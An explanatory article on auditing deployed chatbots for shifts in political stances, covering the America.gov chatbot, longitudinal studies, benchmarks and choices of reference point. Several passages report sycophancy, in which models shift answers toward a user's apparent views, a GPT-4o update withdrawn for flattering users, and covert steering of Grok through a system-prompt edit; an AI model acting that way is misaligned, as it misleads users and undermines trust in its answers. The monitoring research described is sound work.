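# Monitoring deployed AI models for opinion drift without enforcing viewpoint conformity

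## What opinion drift is and why people watch for it

Opinion drift is a change, beyond chance variation, in the positions an AI system's answers take on political, moral or other contested questions. The term refers only to these expressed stances and does not imply that the system believes anything. Stances can change over time, for instance after a new release. They can also differ between users who ask the same thing, or shift within one conversation as the user pushes back. Researchers, journalists and AI companies look for drift by repeatedly asking a system the same questions, called probes, and comparing the answers.

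One example is the chatbot on America.gov, a website President Trump launched on September 29, 2026, where people can ask about federal services and information. When asked that day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". On September 30 it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", as The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the refusals began earlier, while Trump was speaking at the launch event.

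The refusals were temporary and did not affect everyone. At about 9:15 on the morning of September 30, the chatbot refused to tell Axios reporter Avery Lotz who won in 2020, but it told a colleague in northwest Arkansas that Biden had won. By late afternoon it was answering Lotz again. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) lists several possible causes. Someone may have edited the chatbot's instructions. The question may be so close to the boundary of what the system treats as political that the result varies by chance. The site also runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may handle the question differently, and it reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the site's guardrails, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without knowing how the site is set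 up.

### Over time, between users, within a conversation

Most audits look for drift over time. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election almost every day from July to November 2024. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the same model's average answer to that question. Some of the resulting curves jumped and stayed at the new level. A jump in OpenAI's GPT-4o at the start of October coincided with a switch to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models also jumped together on September 3, and no known update explains it.

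These jumps were small in substance. In one answer from before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Kamala Harris was not currently the nominee. In a typical later answer, it still declined but added that the nominees were unconfirmed. The wording changed, but the refusal to predict did not. A measure of changed text can therefore flag answers in which no opinion has drifted, so someone has to read them to check.

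Differences between the answers given to different users are harder to notice, because each user sees only one set. Some of these differences come from accommodation, also called sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer toward the views the user appears to hold. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether this carries over to a new topic by adding a question on gun control to conversations about abortion. Only Grok's answers on gun control matched the political identity the user had shown when discussing abortion.

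The user's language can also matter. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the language of the prompt explains about 7 percent of the total variation in the study's measure of neutrality. Language accounts for 62 percent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 percent, but systematic variation is only 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent comes from differences among the ten prompts within each combination of conditions. The study cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of how the prompts were worded in translation.

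Within a conversation, a model may take a stance only after the user insists, so a test that stops at the first question can wrongly suggest that the model almost never takes sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 3 took a side in at most 8 percent of its replies, both to the opening question and after one message pressing it to answer. After a second such message, it gave a position to 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones, more than for any other group.

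### What a deployed system consists of

A deployed system is the product people use, and the model is only one part of it. The model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A company can replace the weights without renaming the product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The provider also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and that an employee can rewrite without retraining the model. Filters check inputs and outputs, and may refuse a question before it reaches the model. Search brings in web pages, so answers can change when the web changes. Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Routing decides which of several models handles a request. Any of these parts can change without the user being told.

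The same model can therefore give different answers in different products. In a test described in Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Anthropic's Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the programming interface that developers use, Claude declined to answer and referred to "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". On Anthropic's own chat website, it firmly rejected the idea. Cen and colleagues used only programming interfaces, because the chat products limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier chats. Their data therefore cover the models rather than the products that voters used, which may have behaved differently.

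*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) varied the political framing in the system prompt across several models and scored their answers on four political scales. The framing explained 88 to 96 percent of the variation, depending on the scale, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent. The paper attributes the first figure partly to its choice of framings, which span the political range, but treats the second as a real finding. The second figure also calls for some caution, because both are shares of the same total and more extreme framings shrink the model's share. The experiment does show that a few sentences of instruction can move a model's answers much further than the models differ from one another.

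### Why a single audit goes out of date

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist, and Alex Engler, a former White House technology official, write that language models are hard to audit because they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized (DEEP).

A deployed model's answers can change by chance, because search results change, or because the company retunes the model or edits its system prompt, which it does not always disclose. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a project that asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. Two auditors who each tested the model once, a week apart, would have reported different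 refusal rates, and both would have been correct. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing does not prove that OpenAI reacted to the debate.

Chatbot answers are ephemeral. If nobody asked a chatbot a question last year, nobody can find out today how it would have answered then. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* could compare it with the later Grok 4.3 only because an archive of Grok 3 conversations existed from February 2026.

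The models are also embedded in larger software, so a company can change a product's answers by replacing a filter without changing the model. Many products are personalized too, so an audit from a new account only shows the answers given to a user with no history. Such users have become less typical since OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and other companies followed. Embedding and personalization limit what an audit can show, and because filters change and memories grow, they also limit how long its results hold. As a remedy, Metaxa and Engler propose longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions daily or weekly and keeping every answer.

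### Reasons for watching

Many people now get political information from AI models. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally and 39 percent had used it to understand politics at least rarely. In the week before the 2024 UK election, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for election information. "At least rarely" is a low threshold, and these figures measure use more than reliance. Still, one edit to a widely used assistant can change what a very large number of people read on the same day.

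Conversations with AI can also change political attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, agreement moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

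Other experiments have had similar results. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports that AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI's lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the volume of information it can supply.

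All these chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the experiments do not measure the effect of an ordinary assistant whose answers merely lean one way, which is probably smaller. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also doubt that many people outside a paid survey would sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments with a machine. But one of their comparisons is directly relevant to monitoring. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were of equal scale and differed only in the later stages of training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. People using GPT-4o had no simple way to see either change.

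People also watch for drift because whoever controls a system can steer it covertly. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt in a way that shielded Elon Musk from misinformation claims, and the company reversed the edit after users reported it (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025). The New York Times later analyzed thousands of Grok's answers and found that they changed with Musk's interventions, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). Grok's users could read its system prompt, but the America.gov chatbot refused to share its instructions when Axios asked about them. When users can't see the instructions, repeated questioning from outside is one of the few checks available.

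Finally, a change of stance may be a sign of a wider fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter its users, and a model that agrees too readily will also agree with its users' politics. Metaxa and Engler mention an analysis of ChatGPT, which found that its performance on programming and mathematics worsened over time, in some cases substantially. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on persuasion. It shows that faults can affect many kinds of task, but not how often a shift in political answers is an early sign of such a fault.

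### Detecting, judging and correcting

None of these reasons establishes which answers a system ought to give, but much of monitoring doesn't require deciding that. Detecting drift means establishing that answers have changed by more than chance would explain. *Don't Change My View* (2025) does this with a statistical test that flags a shift in a model's answers once it passes a threshold chosen in advance. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so two people who disagree about abortion can still agree that a system refused more questions about it this week than last. Someone still has to pick the topics and the threshold, and those choices determine which changes are detected.

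To judge whether a change is a fault or an improvement, a monitor needs a reference point, and the verdict in the America.gov case depends on which one it uses. Measured against federal records, the chatbot's September 29 answer was accurate and its refusal a day later withheld public information. Under a rule that government services should stay out of political disputes, the first answer was the mistake and the refusal corrected it, though only partly, because the chatbot kept contradicting Trump's claims about inflation. Metaxa and Engler write that trade-offs between political neutrality and accuracy have no "objective" answers, but they doubt that neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on one side. A reader who rejects that view can still use their weekly record of refusals.

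Correcting a system means changing its answers by editing the system prompt, adding a filter or retraining the model. A working detector will flag the correction too, because it is also a change in expressed stances. Correction also requires power over the system, which a company or government may have but the people who detected the change often lack. If those with that power all correct toward the same reference point, the result is viewpoint conformity, in which systems are under pressure to express, or avoid, the same positions on contested questions. Government rules on AI neutrality can add to that pressure. An accurate detector does not prevent conformity, because an official can use the same measurements that reveal a covert edit to find systems that do not yet conform.

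## Choosing what to compare a model's answers with

A monitor can choose among six main reference points: the system's own past answers, the developer's published rules, equal treatment of opposing sides, public opinion, expert consensus on facts, and slant as users perceive it. Each involves a different calculation and a different idea of a good answer, so two monitors with the same data can disagree about whether a model has a problem without either making an error.

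### Past answers and published rules

To compare a system with its past, a monitor collects a baseline set of answers, sorts them into categories such as "favors", "opposes", "balanced" and "refused", and later checks whether the share in each category has changed. A deviation is a change larger than the noise floor, which is how much answers vary when the system has not changed. In August 2025, for example, Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project recorded a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on content related to Israel.

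Comparing a model's answers with its own past answers involves a value judgment, because it treats the past as the standard. A monitor that does this will flag a correction to a long-standing lean but not the lean itself. Comparing only with the previous release can also miss slow drift. If the share of answers favoring one side rises by two points with each release, no single comparison may stand out, but the total after ten releases is 20 points. A monitor can catch both sudden and slow changes by comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well as the previous release.

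Published rules describe what a company intends its models to do. For instance, OpenAI's Model Spec asks for an objective point of view, described as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such rules. They split each company's document into single statements, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, and kept 20 prompts per statement. A judge model then decided whether each answer complied. With each company's own model as the judge, the share of answers that complied was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. These figures are not comparable across companies, because each company's document was different. Google's was a 2022 list of rules for an older chatbot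 called Sparrow.

A badly worded rule can also cause a low score. OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm calls for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked answers that explained how to perform CPR as violations.

When a model's answers are compared with its company's own rules, the company makes the value judgment. A model that faithfully follows a slanted rule gets a perfect score, and a company can change the score of an unchanged model by rewriting the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec usually describes behavior zero to three months ahead of the current models, so some violations only show that a model hasn't caught up yet. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product. Companies' goals differ too. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic aims for even-handedness, OpenAI for objectivity, and Meta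 for a model that can articulate both sides. An answer that draws a firm conclusion from the evidence could meet OpenAI's goal but not Meta's.

### Equal treatment of opposing sides

Even-handedness means helping equally well with opposing positions. To measure it, a monitor sends paired prompts, such as requests for an essay supporting stricter gun permits and an essay opposing them. It then compares the two answers using a rubric with criteria such as effort, quality and refusals. A deviation is a gap that consistently favors one side.

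Someone has to decide which positions should be paired with an opposing one. The Washington Post ran into this problem when it tested chatbots on political questions in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini gave both in more than 90 percent of its answers, including its answer on whether American forces should seize foreign land for its resources. No other model made a case for seizing the land. Under a strict rule of equal treatment, only Gemini passed that question, but someone who thinks conquest is outside legitimate debate would call that answer Gemini's worst.

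The Post's test measured whether each answer was balanced, which is different from whether a model helps both sides equally. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 percent, according to The Decoder. But the Post limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Even if the findings hold, a model that gives only one side's case in 30 words might still write equally good essays for both.

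Many questions also have more than two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on some of 60 questions, vote on other people's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented their views. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. The models scored 0.39 on average, and the answers of all eight combined scored only 0.69.

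The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covers two of them scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints count equally. If 61 percent of participants hold one of those two views and 5 percent hold the other, the score weighted by popularity is 0.66. Choosing between these scores means deciding whether a rare view should count as much as a common one.

### Public opinion, and whose opinion counts

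Another way to judge a model is to give it an opinion poll and compare its answers with those of the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. For each question they recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, which gives a distribution like the percentages in a poll. They defined a model's representativeness as

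R = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − W(D_m(q), D_O(q)) / (N − 1)]

where the sum runs over every question q in the set Q, and |Q| is the number of questions. D_m(q) is the model's distribution of answers, D_O(q) is the public's, and N is the number of options, leaving out refusal. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all of it by one option counts as 1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so each question's score lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

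Suppose a question has four options and everyone in the survey answers "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", is at distance 1 and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always chooses the last option, "not at all", is at distance 3 and scores 0. A plain count of mismatches would give the two models the same score. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately and place a final hedging option, such as "neither", at the average position of the other options.

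The nine models in that study are now out of date. On most topics, their answers agreed with the US public's about as little as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. More recently, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applied the same kind of distance measure to six models' answers to 1,540 Pew questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 most partisan ones. The first range is close to the 50 percent expected from a model with no lean, so the choice of questions greatly affects how partisan a model looks. The paper also argues that such scores partly reflect who the model infers is asking.

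The result also depends on which population the model is compared with. Santurkar and colleagues computed scores for 60 groups, and an OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. No model can score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree with one another. American adults are also an odd standard for a product with users all over the world. The company's own users are no better as a standard, since people may choose a model because they like its answers. The adult population of the country where the user lives is probably the least arbitrary choice, but a model that matched it would have to give different answers in different countries.

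Treating a high score for matching public opinion as the goal has strange consequences. If the public splits 57 to 43 on a question, a perfectly representative model would take one side with 57 of every 100 people who ask and the other side with the remaining 43, chosen at random. It would also repeat false beliefs as often as the public holds them. Santurkar and colleagues describe their dataset as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

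### Slant as users perceive it

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide which answers are slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in total. By this measure, a model deviates when the average judgment of its slant differs from neutral.

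*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers repeated the test on models released by late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models.

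The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of this evidence, because Republican suspicion alone would not easily explain it. But the measure counts an answer as neutral if present-day American readers find it neutral, and Hall concedes that such answers may not be factually correct. A model could also improve its score by sounding hesitant, without presenting any more views. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and the answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful".

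Poole-Dayan and colleagues found some support for this worry. Among the seven models that appeared in both studies, those that readers had judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

Harrison reports that surveys on this scale are too expensive to run regularly, and Hall found that AI graders often disagree with human readers about slant. For now, perceived slant is better suited to occasional checks than to weekly monitoring.

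### Facts, and the conflict between truth and balance

On factual questions, a monitor can compare answers with official records or expert consensus and count the false claims. It may also count answers that present a settled matter as open. Metaxa and Engler report that when the company NewsGuard asked ten leading models about false news claims in late 2025, the models affirmed the claims 35 percent of the time. Someone still has to decide which experts to trust and which parts of a question are factual. For example, researchers can study whether gun permits reduce shootings, but whether a state should require them also depends on how a person weighs safety against liberty.

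Accuracy and balance can conflict, and one experiment suggests that the conflict may begin in training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. They used models of three sizes and four sets of true and false statements, from which they had removed the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements, each pair on one topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

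This does not show that left-leaning statements are true more often. Many political statements express values and are neither true nor false, so a preference for one of them must come from something other than its truth. Fulay and colleagues checked whether style was responsible, for example whether false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negations. Style may explain the result for one of the four training sets but not for the others, and the researchers did not determine the cause. Their models were small even for 2024, and another AI model had written the political statements.

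Metaxa and Engler take such research as a sign that attempts to make models "unbiased" could make them less truthful. That goes beyond the experiment, which found a change in slant after training for truth but didn't test whether training for balance reduces truthfulness.

Hall proposes to resolve the conflict by having a model set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state what the evidence shows when it is overwhelming. The example of failure is from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and its answer left the judgment to each individual. The proposal is sensible, but it shifts the dispute to which evidence is settled, a question Hall calls "enormously difficult".

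### Whether neutrality is possible

Some of these reference points assume that a model could be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is impossible, because a moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, since its effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot fully know the developer's intentions. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings. Because answers vary at random, even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes take a side.

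The point about moderate positions is hard to deny, but the other arguments are weaker. The claim about silence draws on work about public policy and international conflict, where a country that stays out may leave the stronger side to win. A chatbot that declines to judge gun permits leaves its user to look elsewhere, and only research on users could show whether this helps either side. Uncertainty about effects and intentions makes neutrality hard to confirm, but not impossible. Random variation means that not every answer can be neutral, but a model can still treat two sides equally over thousands of answers. Fisher and colleagues accept that limited neutrality may be possible for people who share certain values, such as tolerance. The argument does show that no standard is neutral toward every value, so somebody has to choose which kind of neutrality to aim for.

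Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or label its bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a public account of its biases. A market can offer many systems with different leanings.

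Some of these approximations are incompatible with each other. No system can both treat every user alike and mirror each one, and mirroring is a form of accommodation, which many auditors count as a fault. The last approximation depends on systems differing from one another, so it fails if every company corrects its models toward the same standard.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on different types of question. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8 percent. A monitor can therefore measure how closely a model approximates neutrality, even if perfect neutrality is impossible. But GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75 percent agreement. The researchers also chose the desired response to each type of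 question. They wanted models to affirm universal human rights directly, so they classed Claude as too cautious for giving several views on 68.8 percent of those questions, although the same answers would be acceptable under a rule of presenting both sides.

### One set of answers, six results

In this invented example, a monitor asks a model 100 times whether gun permit rules should be stricter. The model favors stricter rules in 60 answers, opposes them in 10 and gives a balanced account in 30. The counts for the previous release were 50, 10 and 40. In a poll with only two options, 57 percent of the public favored stricter rules and 43 percent opposed them. Fact-checkers find errors in 4 of the 100 answers. On average, Democratic readers rate the answers as neutral, while Republican readers rate them as left-leaning.

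| Reference point | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own past answers | 60 favor stricter rules, up from 50 | Possible drift, but chance could explain it |
| A published rule against taking sides | 70 answers take a side, up from 60 | Most answers break the rule, as they did before |
| Public opinion | 60 to 10, against 57 to 43 | Depends on how the monitor treats balanced answers |
| Expert consensus on facts | Errors in 4 answers | Mostly accurate, with 4 answers to correct |
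| Perceived slant | Neutral to Democrats, left-leaning to Republicans | Depends on the reader's party |
| Equal treatment | No paired prompts | No verdict possible |

The first verdict is uncertain because the samples are small. If the model had not changed and the answers were independent, a gap of ten points or more would still appear about one time in six.

Whether the model has moved closer to public opinion since the previous release depends on how the monitor counts the 30 balanced answers. If the monitor leaves them out, as OpinionQA does with refusals, 60 of the remaining 70 answers (86 percent) favor stricter rules, compared with 57 percent of the public. The representativeness score is then 0.71, down from 0.74, which means the model has moved away from public opinion. If the monitor instead places balanced answers halfway between the two sides, as OpinionQA does with hedging options,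 the score is 0.82, up from 0.80.

These data can't be used to judge whether the model treats people equally, because all 100 answers respond to the same question and equal treatment concerns people who want help with opposite things. A model whose answers split 60, 10 and 30 might write equally strong letters to a legislator for and against stricter permits, or it might refuse to write one of them.

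Acting on the result of one comparison can also change the result of another. If the company made all 100 answers balanced, the model would follow the published rule perfectly, but the comparison with its own past would show a large drift.

### Choosing by purpose

The best reference point depends on what someone will do with the result. Comparing a system's answers with its past answers can reveal an undisclosed change, and comparing them with the company's published rules can show whether the company is keeping its promises. Paired prompts can show whether people with different politics get equally good help, and records or expert consensus can show whether a system misinforms them. Public opinion data show whose views the answers resemble, and measures of perceived slant show who is likely to distrust them, but neither establishes what the answers should be.

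People monitoring a model should choose what to compare its answers with, and decide how to count balanced answers and refusals, before collecting data. Otherwise they can pick whichever comparison gives the result they want. If a question has a settled factual answer, accuracy should come before balance, because giving equal weight to a true claim and a false one misleads the reader.

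## Writing the test questions and keeping them current

After choosing a reference point, a monitor has to decide what to ask. Most audits use political questionnaires written for people. In newer ones, a model votes on real referendum proposals, writes essays and posts, plays a role in a political conflict, or responds to politicians on social media. The choice matters because the same model can look left-wing on one of these tests and centrist on another.

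### Questionnaires and their critics

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. A program can score the quiz, so repeating it on many models takes little effort. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a "consistent and tractable basis" for large comparisons, but concedes that fixed answers miss much of what open-ended replies contain.

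Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that real users rarely ask multiple-choice survey questions. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass quiz to language models, 10 of which used prompts that pushed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, five of the ten models they tested picked an option at most once in 62 statements. Many of the other replies gave arguments for both sides, which the quiz cannot score.

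They then compared forced choices with longer writing, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the same statement, using two models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it had to pick an option, but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, so part of the effect may be a habit of agreeing when picking an option or disagreeing when writing, whatever the topic. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so even the written answers were not entirely free.

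Newer evidence makes questionnaire scores look more stable. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to 26 models. They also varied the introductory wording in ten ways for seven of the models, based on the variants from the 2024 study. Differences between models explained 90 to 98 percent of the variance in scores on the scales they list, and wording explained less than 2 percent.

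The two results are compatible. The share of variance explained by wording depends on how far apart the models are, so wording can have little effect on the ranking of very different models and still move one model's score enough to look like drift. Someone monitoring a single product needs to know how far its score moves, which a percentage of variance does not show.

Sakhawat and colleagues also raise doubts about what the quiz measures. Across models, its social scale barely correlated with another questionnaire's scale for attitudes to authority (0.03) but correlated strongly with a scale for cultural progressivism (0.72). A model's position on the questionnaires did not predict its errors in labeling the political bias of 1,063 news articles.

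### Votes on real proposals

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire with their answers on concrete decisions. The questionnaire was Smartvote, a Swiss voter guide that asks, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The decisions were 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, including one on banning face coverings. In the main test, each model received the proposal's title, date and the summary from the government's official booklet, and had to reply with only "Ja" or "Nein".

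Eight models gave enough answers to compare. On Smartvote, they agreed most with the left-wing parties, and the correlation between how far right a party was and its agreement with the model averaged −0.77. On the referendums, that correlation averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with center or center-right parties. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the center-right FDP fell by only 6.

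One explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to move away from them. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected conservative ones (94 percent) about as often as progressive ones (91 percent). The comparison is imperfect because Smartvote has four possible answers and a referendum has two, which lowers agreement in general, and because none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant by itself. But all eight moved in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance. A left-leaning questionnaire score therefore doesn't establish how a model will judge an actual bill.

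### Writing tasks

Many people ask chatbots to write something, but few ask for a one-word vote. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a large set of writing tasks, from real conversations. They filtered 1.77 million opening messages from users down to about 32,000 on political issues, grouped similar messages and extracted 212 issues. Annotators then removed the topic and any slant from the requests for writing help but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. One resulting template is "write me a poeem about", followed by the issue.

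Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining 212 issues, 3 versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. If a model's texts on the neutral version mostly favor one side across many templates, the model has a default stance on that issue. Monitors can keep the templates and substitute their own issues. The conversations came partly from free research websites and from people who chose to share their chats, so the tasks are realistic but may not be typical of current use.

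In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 issues with 77 translated templates and three framings, and collected 148,302 responses from six models. Another model labeled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2). On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts scored +2, one scored +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2. Excluding three refusals, Grok's average was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other five models.

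With the neutral versions, GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok's were mostly one-sided in favor of the proposal on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, not even leaving the EU or NATO. The wording probably contributed to this. The study's example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already calls for only one side of the argument. Bruinsma and colleagues accept that the wording and choice of proposals may partly explain the result.

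The five models other than Grok leaned in favor of a third legal gender, which is a progressive proposal, but also of repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which is a conservative one. An auditor who had asked about only one of these proposals would have called the models progressive or conservative depending on which one it was.

### Role-play and politicians' posts

Role-play puts a model under pressure to take a position. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios with four stages each. In one about gender and sports, the model plays the parent of a team captain who thinks a situation is unfair but is afraid to speak. The model has to decide whether her chance to compete or her social and moral standing is non-negotiable. Judge models rated how strongly each reply committed to a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions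 and 4.47 across the stages of the role-play.

Rewording a scenario also changed the scores more in the later stages, where the answers were stronger. A model that has to name something non-negotiable will usually name something, so its choice reveals little about what it would tell a user who just asks about the law. Role-play is better for finding stances that a model rarely expresses than for tracking the answers most people get.

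*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries, with 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each. An invented example is a post in which an opposition leader says a new fuel tax is theft. The model first identifies the post's position, then answers five differently worded questions with "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". In two further tests, it writes a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the post.

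Osman and colleagues left out cases where a model gave conflicting answers to the same post. That makes sense for describing settled stances, but a monitor should keep those cases because inconsistent answers may be the first sign that a stance is changing.

### How wording, order and language create false drift

False drift arises when an auditor changes a question's wording between rounds of testing, or when a new model responds differently to the same wording. A badly worded question distorts every round, but it doesn't necessarily make a model's opinions appear to change. Even small edits can create false drift. In the 2024 study, asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements moved it further on the Political Compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of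 the 62 statements.

Röttger and colleagues, citing other research, note that the order of the answer options can also affect which one a model chooses. A monitor can rotate the options through several orders and use the same orders in every round. Asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones.

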